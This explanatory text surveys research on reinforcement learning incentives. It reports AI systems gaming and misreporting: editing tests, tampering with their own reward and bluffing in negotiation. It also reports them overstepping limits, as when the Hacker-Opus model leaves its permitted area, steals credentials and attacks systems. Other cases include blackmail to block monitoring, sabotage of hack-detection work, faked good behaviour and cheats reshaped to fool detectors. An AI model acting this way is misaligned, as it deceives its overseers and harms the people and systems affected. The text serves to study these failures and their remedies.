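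Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied the players' conversation in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, and told the people that a program was playing. Copies of Cicero won 20 of the games. They held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every player had been equally strong. Comparing results by country is more informative. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while people finished with 1.0. As Italy, which needs more careful coordination, Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

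To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded each player's intended moves before the messages began. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that was not in their original plan.

| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% |

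Cicero was about half as persuasive as a person. People judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, twice the rate for messages from other people, which may be partly because they knew a program was in the game. However, an automatic detector of broken commitments flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero. These rates are rough because about half of the detector's flags were wrong.

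People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. They marked 273 of about 5,150 messages to Cicero (5.3%) as deliberate lies, compared with 45 of about 2,280 messages to other people (2.0%).

In a separate test, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero and let only three of the seven send messages. The best form of communication gained them an average of 0.2 supply centres, which could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres. Cicero seems to win mainly through its moves, at least in games with ten-minute turns. Its messages might matter more in slower games, where players have longer to build alliances.

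### A buyer rewarded for the price

Developers can now train a language model's messages directly on the outcome of a negotiation. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with a buyer that haggles over one product at a time, using products and prices from Amazon listings. The buyer has a private budget, the seller has a private cost, and they have six rounds to agree. In each round, the buyer writes a private thought, a message to the seller and a formal action, such as an offer of $35.

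If they reach a deal, the buyer's reward is

$$R = \frac{\text{budget} - \text{price}}{|\text{budget} - \text{cost}|}$$

With a budget of $50, a cost of $30 and a price of $35, the buyer's reward is 15/20 = 0.75. Paying the full $50 earns 0, and getting the product at cost earns 1. Ending without a deal also earns 0. If the buyer offers more than its budget or breaks the required format, the episode ends with a reward of −1. For some products the cost is above the budget, so the buyer does best to walk away.

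Since this reward has no penalty for failing to reach a deal, it favours hard bargaining. Suppose the seller in the example offers $45, which would give the buyer a reward of 0.25. Holding out for $35 has a higher expected reward if the seller gives in more than a third of the time.

The buyer and seller both started as Qwen3-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, but only the buyer learned. The software stopped the seller from selling below cost, so the buyer could not profit from that mistake. In each of 60 training steps, the buyer negotiated eight times over each of 64 products, and group-relative scoring compared the eight attempts for each product. Liu and colleagues divide the training into four phases.

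| Training steps | The buyer's behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Its opening offers fall quickly | It captures more of the available savings |
| 12–20 | Its openings become extremely low | More talks end without a deal, and the average reward levels off |
| 20–30 | It opens slightly higher | The share of talks that end in a deal recovers |
| 30–60 | Its openings fall again and it argues over more rounds | About 90% of talks end in a deal, at better prices |

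The second phase shows how an agent can overshoot. Suppose an extreme opening earns 0.9 when it works but works only half the time, so it averages 0.45. A milder opening that earns 0.6 and works nine times out of ten averages 0.54. Early on, every lower offer had seemed to earn the buyer more, and it found the limit only by offering too little.

Liu and colleagues attribute the fourth phase to better persuasion, because low opening offers no longer drove the seller away. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the training curves and transcripts. To separate persuasion from better-timed offers, they would have had to test a buyer that sent the same offers without the arguments.

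The trained buyer bargained far better than the original over 128 products it had not seen in training. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting.

| Buyer | Average reward | Talks that ended in a deal | Share of savings captured per deal | Offers above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before training | 0.013 | 73.4% | 23.9% | 10.35% |
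| Qwen3-30B after training | 0.766 | 92.0% | 83.9% | 0.10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.402 | 91.8% | 43.8% | 0% |

GPT-5.4 made deals as often as the trained buyer but on worse terms. The comparison favours the trained buyer, which had negotiated about 30,000 times against the same seller, whereas GPT-5.4 had no practice at the task. The trained buyer could have learned the seller's weaknesses, as the adversary learned KataGo's.

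For this reason, the test against an unfamiliar seller is more informative. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's reward fell to 0.408, but GPT-5.4 as the buyer earned only 0.182. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75.0% of these talks, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. Liu and colleagues report 0.408 as both the average over all talks and the average per deal, which doesn't fit with a quarter of the talks failing. If 0.408 is the average per deal, the average over all talks is about 0.31, and the trained buyer still earned more than GPT-5.4.

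The buyer also kept an advantage when Liu and colleagues changed the seller's manner. It earned 0.70 from a seller that begged for a higher price and 0.50 from one that insulted it. Against a seller instructed to refuse almost every offer, it earned only 0.12 but reached a deal in 40% of negotiations, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

### What the buyer said about its budget

One pair of transcripts shows how the buyer's messages changed. The buyer has a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that lists at $70 and costs the seller $23.24. Before training, the buyer opened at $50, then offered $56 and told the seller this was its maximum. The seller accepted, so the buyer earned 0.

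After training, the buyer opened at $10 and moved to $25. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer offered $30 and wrote, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted, and the buyer earned 26/32.76, or about 0.79. The buyer's statement was false. In its private thought just before the message, it had noted that $35 was still under its budget of $56.

The reward depended on the price, the budget and the format, but not on honesty. If a false claim led to a lower price, training made similar claims more likely, as it would have for a true statement that worked equally well. The buyer could have stayed honest without revealing its budget by offering $30 and saying nothing about its limit.

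A single transcript is not enough to tell how often the trained buyer bluffed, or how much of its bluffing came from RL. The buyer's instructions included a sample reply that offers $10 for an apple and says the buyer is on a tight budget, and the trained buyer opened in almost the same way. RL may have strengthened a tactic that was already available. The seller, which had no RL training for this task, also bluffed when it wrote that it could not go below $30.

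Many people accept such bluffs as part of haggling. A designer who doesn't want them has to change the reward or restrict what the agent may write. For example, a program could compare each statement about the budget with the real figure and give a reward of −1 for a false one. This would penalize a false "I can go no higher" but not a vague remark that leaves the same impression.

### When no deal is the worst outcome

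In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) scored failure to reach a deal differently. They trained sellers to negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms, such as the price, the delivery date and a service plan. A seller earned between 0 for the worst possible contract and 1 for the best, but −0.3 if it made no deal, so even the worst contract was better than walking away. The reward also included small penalties for malformed replies and long negotiations.

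The penalty for failed talks makes holding out riskier. Suppose a seller can accept a contract worth 0.2 or hold out for one worth 0.6. If failure brought 0, the seller should hold out whenever its chance of success is above 33%. If failure brings −0.3, the chance has to be above 56%. The penalty suits a company that loses a customer whenever talks fail, but a seller with another buyer waiting should be able to refuse a bad contract.

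Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, as sellers against buyers played by two OpenAI models. They tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations, half with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and half with GPT-5.6-Terra, a newer OpenAI model, neither of which was used in training. Scores range from −0.3 to 1.

| Parameters | Score before training | Gain at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
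|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.42 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.43 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.53 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.54 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest learned almost nothing. But at the higher rate, the 4.5-billion-parameter model gained the most, with about half as many training steps. A small model's failure to learn can therefore result from the training settings. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each version only once, and the two smaller models differ in design from the larger ones, so the table doesn't show how the gain depends on size.

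Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest model at ten times the standard rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, but nearly all of the gain seems to have come from GPT-5.6-Terra, the test buyer from the same family as the training buyers. The model scored 0.175 higher against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude, compared with a gap of 0.032 to 0.079 for the other versions of the same model. With only one test buyer from each family, they could not tell whether the family mattered or just the particular model.

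The quality of this seller's messages had also collapsed. In 92% of its turns, the text the buyer read included a fragment of the computer code for the offer, and more than half of its messages began with "I appreciate". The average score alone would not have shown either problem.

A contract with several terms can leave both sides better off, for instance if the seller concedes a delivery date that matters only to the buyer. To see whether the larger sellers had learned to make such deals, Tabacof and Joglekar compared their gains with the buyers' losses. At the standard learning rate, the buyers lost about 90% of what the two larger sellers gained, so the training had mostly moved value from buyers to sellers. At three times that rate, the buyers lost about half as much as the sellers gained, and the combined value of the contracts rose. The reward didn't include the buyer's interests,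 so any benefit to both sides was a by-product.

These gains are much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found, but we can't attribute the difference to the scoring of failure alone, because the studies also differ in which side learned, how many terms the parties discussed, which models played the other side and how well the models did before training. For example, Tabacof and Joglekar's 12-billion-parameter model scored about as high before training as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra did as sellers.

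Both studies used language models as the other party and did not test their agents against people. In the 2017 experiment with books, hats and balls, RL raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against a simulated partner but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The new models write far better than the 2017 ones, so this may not happen again, but a person may resent a $10 offer for a $70 bottle in a way the simulated seller did not.

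### Fighting over apples

An agent can also affect others without sending messages. In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind published *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, which studied simple video games in which cooperation takes many steps instead of a single choice. In one game, Gathering, two agents collect apples that grow back after a while, and each apple brings a reward of 1. Each agent can also fire a beam at the other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a time. The hits themselves bring neither agent a reward or penalty.

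Each agent learned separately, using Q-learning with a neural network. The agents mostly left each other alone when apples grew back quickly, but learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce.

The difference arises because aggression gains an agent more apples only when they are scarce. Suppose each agent can pick at most 10 apples a minute. If 40 grow back each minute, both can pick 10, and firing only wastes time. If just 10 grow back, two peaceful agents get 5 each, but an agent that removes the other can get all 10 until its rival returns. The designers gave no reward for aggression itself, but the agents learned it where it led to more apples.

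In another game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt a moving prey and both receive a reward if they are close together when one catches it. Agents hunted together more often when a joint catch brought a larger reward. Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the agents' networks and found that larger networks made them more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, perhaps because aiming a beam and coordinating a hunt are both difficult to learn. The effect of greater ability on the agents' behaviour therefore depended on what the game rewarded.

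### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

When two sellers avoid undercutting each other, they cooperate at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and three other economists tested whether RL agents would learn to do this.

In the simulated market, two firms sold similar products. In every period, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices, and its reward was its own profit. The programs used ordinary Q-learning with a table. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 states. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate or described how to punish a rival.

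In the main version of the market, the price in a one-period Nash equilibrium was about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. The programs usually settled between these prices. To measure the result, Calvano and colleagues used the share of the possible extra profit that the firms captured:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{average profit} - \text{competitive profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{competitive profit}}$$

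A Δ of 0 means full competition, and a Δ of 1 means the two firms together earn as much as a monopolist. In most settings, Δ was between 0.7 and 0.9. It was lower with three or four firms, but still well above 0.

High prices alone don't prove that the programs had learned to collude, since the programs might have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until the programs' behavior had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to the old price. This response usually made the first cut unprofitable, and it resembles the temporary retaliation that can sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers made the programs give less weight to future profits, the extra profit fell, as the theory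 predicts.

The simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. With one price change an hour, 500,000 periods would take 57 years, so firms could not let such programs learn from scratch in a real market. Firms could train the programs in a simulation first, but a program trained that way might face a rival with very different software.

German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public authority, provide evidence from a real market. In a 2020 working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often and respond to rivals faster.

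Stations that appeared to have adopted the software raised their margins by about 9% on average, but only where they had competitors nearby. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it, but rose by about 28% when both did. If the software had merely helped stations judge better what customers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

The increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay is consistent with the programs needing time to learn that undercutting is unprofitable, although station managers could also have learned this by watching their rivals. Stations chose whether to adopt the software, so adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. Assad and colleagues tried to correct for this by using the adoption decisions of each brand's other stations.

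Nobody outside the companies knows whether the software used RL. A fixed rule that matches every price cut could also keep prices high, because a station gains little from a cut that its rival copies within minutes. The petrol stations are therefore evidence that pricing algorithms can weaken competition, but only the simulations show that RL agents can learn to do so by themselves.

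## Experiments with flawed rewards

Researchers who run an experiment choose the reward themselves, unlike outside observers of the petrol stations, so they can find out where it differs from what they want. They can then measure performance on the true objective separately and see how training changes it.

### Points without progress

The best-known example is in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a December 2016 OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the agent's reward was its score. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way, but on average it scored about 20% more than human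 players.

That flaw was an accident, and one boat is too little evidence to tell which agents will exploit such flaws. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt deliberately wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' ability by changing, for example, the network size, the length of training or the precision of the agent's actions. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases the true reward dropped suddenly once agents passed a certain level of ability, because they switched to a different kind of behaviour.

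In one traffic task, cars had to merge from a ramp onto a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Larger networks learned to block the ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could keep moving fast. Suppose ten cars drive at 30 metres per second while one waits on the ramp, so the average is 27.3. If the waiting car merges and all eleven then drive at 25, the average falls. The proxy reward is therefore higher if the waiting car stays on the ramp and never finishes its journey. A designer who had tested only small networks might not have seen this behaviour.

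More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models a set of small grid puzzles. Each puzzle has a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what its designers wanted. In one, a shortcut breaks a safety rule, but the visible reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged 28.1 on the visible reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. All the models they tested took the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present, so GPT-5-mini was not hiding anything from the supervisor.

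Their version of the boat race is weaker evidence of reward exploitation than it looks. GPT-5-mini stepped back and forth between two squares to collect points from the same arrow, much like the CoastRunners boat. But it averaged only 9.4 points, while a Qwen model that went round the course averaged 24.1. Because GPT-5-mini did badly on points as well as on the race, its behavior looks more like getting stuck than exploiting the reward.

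Çağatan and Zhao then used RL to train open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the puzzles. Training raised the visible reward but not the hidden score, so the gap between them grew. They attribute this to a failure of exploration, in which the models settled on repeating what already earned some reward at the start before they had tried the safer route. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

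### Too much optimisation of a learned reward

A reward model trained on human preferences has many small errors instead of one obvious flaw. To measure their effect, researchers need a true score for every reply, which is expensive to get from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

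The gold score first rose and then fell. With RL, it closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy from the original model. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors lower it.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. The gold score rises steeply to 1 at a distance $d$ of 1, then flattens and peaks at about 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. It then falls slowly, to 0.98 when $d$ is 5 and to 0 when $d$ is 7.4, where the model is no better than before training. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

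The peak is where the slope, α − β log $d$ − β, equals 0, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

A slightly better proxy can therefore make a large difference. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 2.7 to 4.5 and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that α stayed about the same for proxies of every size, while β changed smoothly with size, so they could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. They note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

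They also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ replies and the proxy picks one. This changes none of the model's parameters, but a proxy that chooses among enough replies will also find the ones it overrates. The formula in this case is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fit, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

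Random errors in the proxy do not by themselves explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves with equal variance. Each extra proxy point then adds half a point to the gold score on average. If the noise has a quarter of the gold score's variance, each proxy point adds 0.8 points. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise must have a different distribution or that something other than noise causes the fall. In language models, one possible cause is a feature that usually accompanies good replies but does not make them good. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists length, polite formatting and agreement with the user among these features.

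Unlike Pan's more capable agents, the larger language model did not over-optimise more than the smaller one. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both. Two sizes are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that ability matters more when it makes a new kind of behaviour possible, such as blocking a ramp.

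The penalty that developers subtract from the reward when the policy moves away from the original model also did less than expected. In these experiments it had the same effect as stopping training early. The policy ended up closer to the original model, but at any given distance its gold score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

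Some developers train the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model, but the problem remains. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits these methods, with the share of replies that GPT-4 preferred to human-written ones in place of the gold score.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons and steady improvement above that, without a clear formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If the developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a distance of $K$, measured by KL, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

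$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If $K$ is too small, the developer wastes data, and if $K$ is much larger than $\log M$, training goes further than the data can support. To double the square root of $\log M$, the developer must raise $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion.

Aouad and colleagues derived this from a simplified model in which the true rewards of replies follow a bell curve. They then tested the dependence on $M$ with 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score. A curve based on log $M$ without the square root explained 99.0%, which is hardly different, but the square root fit better for larger proxies. Growth in proportion to $M$ explained only 57%, so it is clearly wrong.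 They used best-of-$n$ sampling and a mathematical stand-in for RL, so nobody has yet shown that the same curve holds for full RL training with human judges.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

In all these cases, the reward itself was wrong, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that matches exactly what the designer wants. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with the video-game agent that learned to run right instead of collecting a coin.

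In the game CoinRun, the player crosses a level full of obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is more worrying than an agent that fails in a new level, because an agent that keeps its skills can do more in pursuit of the wrong aim.

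The agent missed the coin much less often when the researchers put it in random places in a small share of the training levels. A better reward function would not have helped, because both aims brought the same reward in every original training level.

In another of their games, an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training, so picking them up always made sense. In a test with many keys and few chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

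The CoinRun and boat agents both seem to ignore the task, but they need different remedies. The boat's designers had to fix the score. Training the agent on more varied courses alone might have taught it to look for a lagoon in each one.

### Whether trained systems seek reward

The coin experiment fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens the computations that led to it without necessarily becoming the agent's goal. In a policy-gradient update, the return only scales the change in the network's parameters, so the network doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or represent it.

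But the same mechanism can produce a system that pursues reward. If a language model works out what the grader probably checks, writes an answer to match and receives a high reward, the update strengthens that computation. Guessing what a grader checks helps on almost any task, so longer training gives it many chances to be reinforced.

Højmark and colleagues, whose late version of o3 broke its promise far more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, also tested choices with no moral content. An example is whether to build a list in Python with one compact expression or with a loop. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents in which graders prefer the compact form and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then measured

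$$\text{gap} = P(\text{compact} \mid \text{graders prefer compact}) - P(\text{compact} \mid \text{graders prefer loops})$$

If the first copy uses the compact form 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points, and the model follows the grader. A gap of −80 points would mean it follows the users.

The documents need to give users and the grader opposing preferences because a model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader wants. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference, and models changed their style by about the same amount whether the preference was the users' or the grader's.

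They applied the method to four versions of o3 from different stages of RL and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the tendency to favor one over the other changed much less, so later versions were not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and it comes from a single training run.

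Models that had learned to cheat showed a larger effect. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had used RL to train two open models on coding tasks in which they could edit the tests, and both learned to edit them. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in favour of the grader on the list-building choice was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something more general than how to edit tests.

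These results are strong evidence that reward matters to what trained models pursue, but they don't show that the models value reward above everything else. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader with only a few other parties, mostly on short coding tasks, and the documents sometimes failed to influence behaviour in more complex settings. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning many times before the method worked, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that it doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

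### From cheating to worse behaviour

A model that edits its tests wastes its developer's time, but researchers are more concerned that learning to cheat could change how the model behaves in situations unrelated to tests. They call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour *emergent misalignment*.

In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious ways of gaming a task, beginning with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model changed that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, about 0.14%, although its training had not included this. A model without the training never did so in 100,000 attempts. The researchers had designed the earlier tasks to lead towards this behaviour.

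In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used coding environments from the company's real training. They picked environments with known loopholes, such as ending the program before the tests could fail, and told the model about them in documents or prompts. The model learned to use the loopholes through RL, with no further training in bad behaviour.

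As the model began to cheat, its scores also worsened on tests unrelated to passing code checks. When the researchers asked about its goals, its private reasoning in about half of the responses included a plan to appear well-behaved while hiding a harmful aim. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in conversations that resembled the training data, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it used software tools, so a developer who checked only the conversations would have missed the problem.

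Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result outside Anthropic with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect, and gave the model hints about how to cheat. By the end of the RL stage, which lasted only 24 steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then scored worse on various tests for misconduct. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to stop its developers from introducing a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague to gain a larger role.

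For their most useful comparison, the researchers trained models on the same problems after closing the loopholes. These models showed no such rise, and neither did models that happened never to discover the cheating. So the spread came with learning to cheat, not with RL on programming problems in general.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a much larger experiment. Its researchers trained a model the size of Opus, one of the company's large models, on 80 environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew were hackable. They called the model Hacker-Opus and considered it a plausible picture of what a normal training run would produce without the company's usual efforts to prevent and detect cheating.

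Hacker-Opus learned to cheat in training and then behaved worse in simulations. In several cybersecurity exercises, some modelled on real incidents from 2026, it left the area it had permission to work in, stole login details and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one exercise it went ahead after describing its target as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, gave dangerous advice when a grader appeared to favour it, and tried to get past safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The version saved before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

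When a test had no clear grader, or no misconduct that would bring a high reward, the model appeared to behave as its developers intended. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current episode. When it did misbehave, its written reasoning focused heavily on satisfying the grader or getting a high score.

Hacker-Opus therefore behaved differently from the 2025 model, which had sabotaged safety research and described harmful aims when asked about its goals. The experiments show that learning to cheat can lead to worse conduct, but the kind of conduct differed between them. Hacker-Opus looks like the reward-seeker that Højmark and colleagues tried to measure, because it did harm when that helped its score. Such a model might be easier to predict than one with hostile aims of its own, but ordinary tests of good behaviour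 can miss it because many of them don't reward misbehaviour.

### Closing loopholes and giving permission

If cheating causes the wider problem, the most direct remedy is to make cheating impossible. This worked for Jose and Stastny, who knew every loophole because they had built the environment. A developer with thousands of environments has to find the loopholes first, and after the developer closes one, the agent may exploit another.

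In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model could edit the tests, 19.4% of its attempts in the training set contained some form of cheating, nearly always a change to the tests. When the tests were read-only, the figure was 20.1%, because the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and printed the expected answers. The prompt for the read-only version mentioned this trick and allowed it, so the result shows that making the tests read-only doesn't prevent cheating, but not that the model would have found the trick unaided.

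MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its misconduct on the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. Jose and Stastny's inoculated models also cheated, but their misconduct scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

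Both groups of models practised the same kinds of cheating for the same reward, and the only difference was whether the prompt allowed it. The likely explanation for the effect is that a language model has learned from human writing that people who cheat also tend to lie and do harm, so training it to break rules makes it generally behave more like such people. Using a trick doesn't break a rule if the prompt allows it.

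Inoculation stops the spread but not the cheating, which it can even speed up. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and others in which the prompt had no measurable benefit on the models tested. Nobody has established why the results differ.

Jose and Stastny tested whether a developer could give the permission in advance, so that it would still protect a model when someone else trained it later. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find and repair weaknesses. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after RL, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. On a misconduct scale from 0 to 1, the runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the runs without them.

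When the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions, however, models that later learned to cheat also adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily undo an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an earlier, preliminary study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that documents on the subject could increase or decrease a model's cheating. A model's stated opinion about cheating is therefore poor evidence of what it will learn from cheating.

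### Penalties that are too small

Developers can also leave the loopholes open and punish the model for using them. Jiang and colleagues built a detector that reads the network's internal activity while it writes code and gives each attempt a score ψ between 0 and 1 for how much it looks like cheating. They then trained Qwen3-8B with group-relative RL and the reward

$$r = R - \lambda \psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the program passes the visible tests and 0 if it fails, and λ is the size of the penalty. For a cheat that passes and that the detector recognises with full certainty, the reward is 1 − λ. An honest failure that the detector scores at 0 earns 0.

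The table shows results on new problems for one set of 120-step runs. The last two columns show how many of the passing programs cheated and how many of all attempts passed without cheating.

| Penalty λ | Reward for a fully detected cheat that passes | Cheating among passes | Honest passes among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
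| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, even a cheat that the detector was certain about earned more than an honest failure, so the penalty had almost no effect. The inequality for when cheating is worthwhile therefore held in a real training run. If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the eighth cheats for a reward of 0.5, the cheat still has the highest reward in its group, and training makes it more likely. At λ = 1, a cheat that the detector scores at 0.9 still earns 0.1.

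In another set of runs, a penalty of 2 was enough to reduce cheating to 2.4% of passes. Across all the settings tested, penalties of 2 or 10 reduced it from 82–91% to 1–5%. Honest passes became more than three times as common, although a very large penalty could have discouraged honest solutions too if the detector had often flagged them by mistake.

The length of training also mattered. At λ = 1, runs that lasted 260 to 360 steps ended with no cheats among their passes, possibly because a detected cheat gets a reward of about 0 and an honest pass about 1, so honest attempts bring more reward once the model can solve enough problems. But with a different detector, which questions the model about its honesty and reads its internal activity, 50.9% of passes at the same stage of training were still cheats.

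A penalty can also train the model to avoid detection. Jiang and colleagues showed this with a simple detector that used only the words in the finished files. Before training, it distinguished cheats from honest solutions well. By step 240, the model's cheats contained few comments, and the detector gave 339 of 344 of them a score below 0.5. Cheats again made up 46% of the passing attempts in training. The detector based on internal activity, which had not been used during this run, still flagged 96% of the cheats.

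Training reinforced whatever the undetected cheats had in common, including the lack of comments, so the model did not have to plan this deception. The detector based on internal activity kept working under such pressure for up to 360 steps in one small model. This is encouraging, but the experiment was far smaller than commercial training. It is safest to keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that developers can still see whether cheating has stopped or only changed its appearance.

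### How the set-up affects the rate

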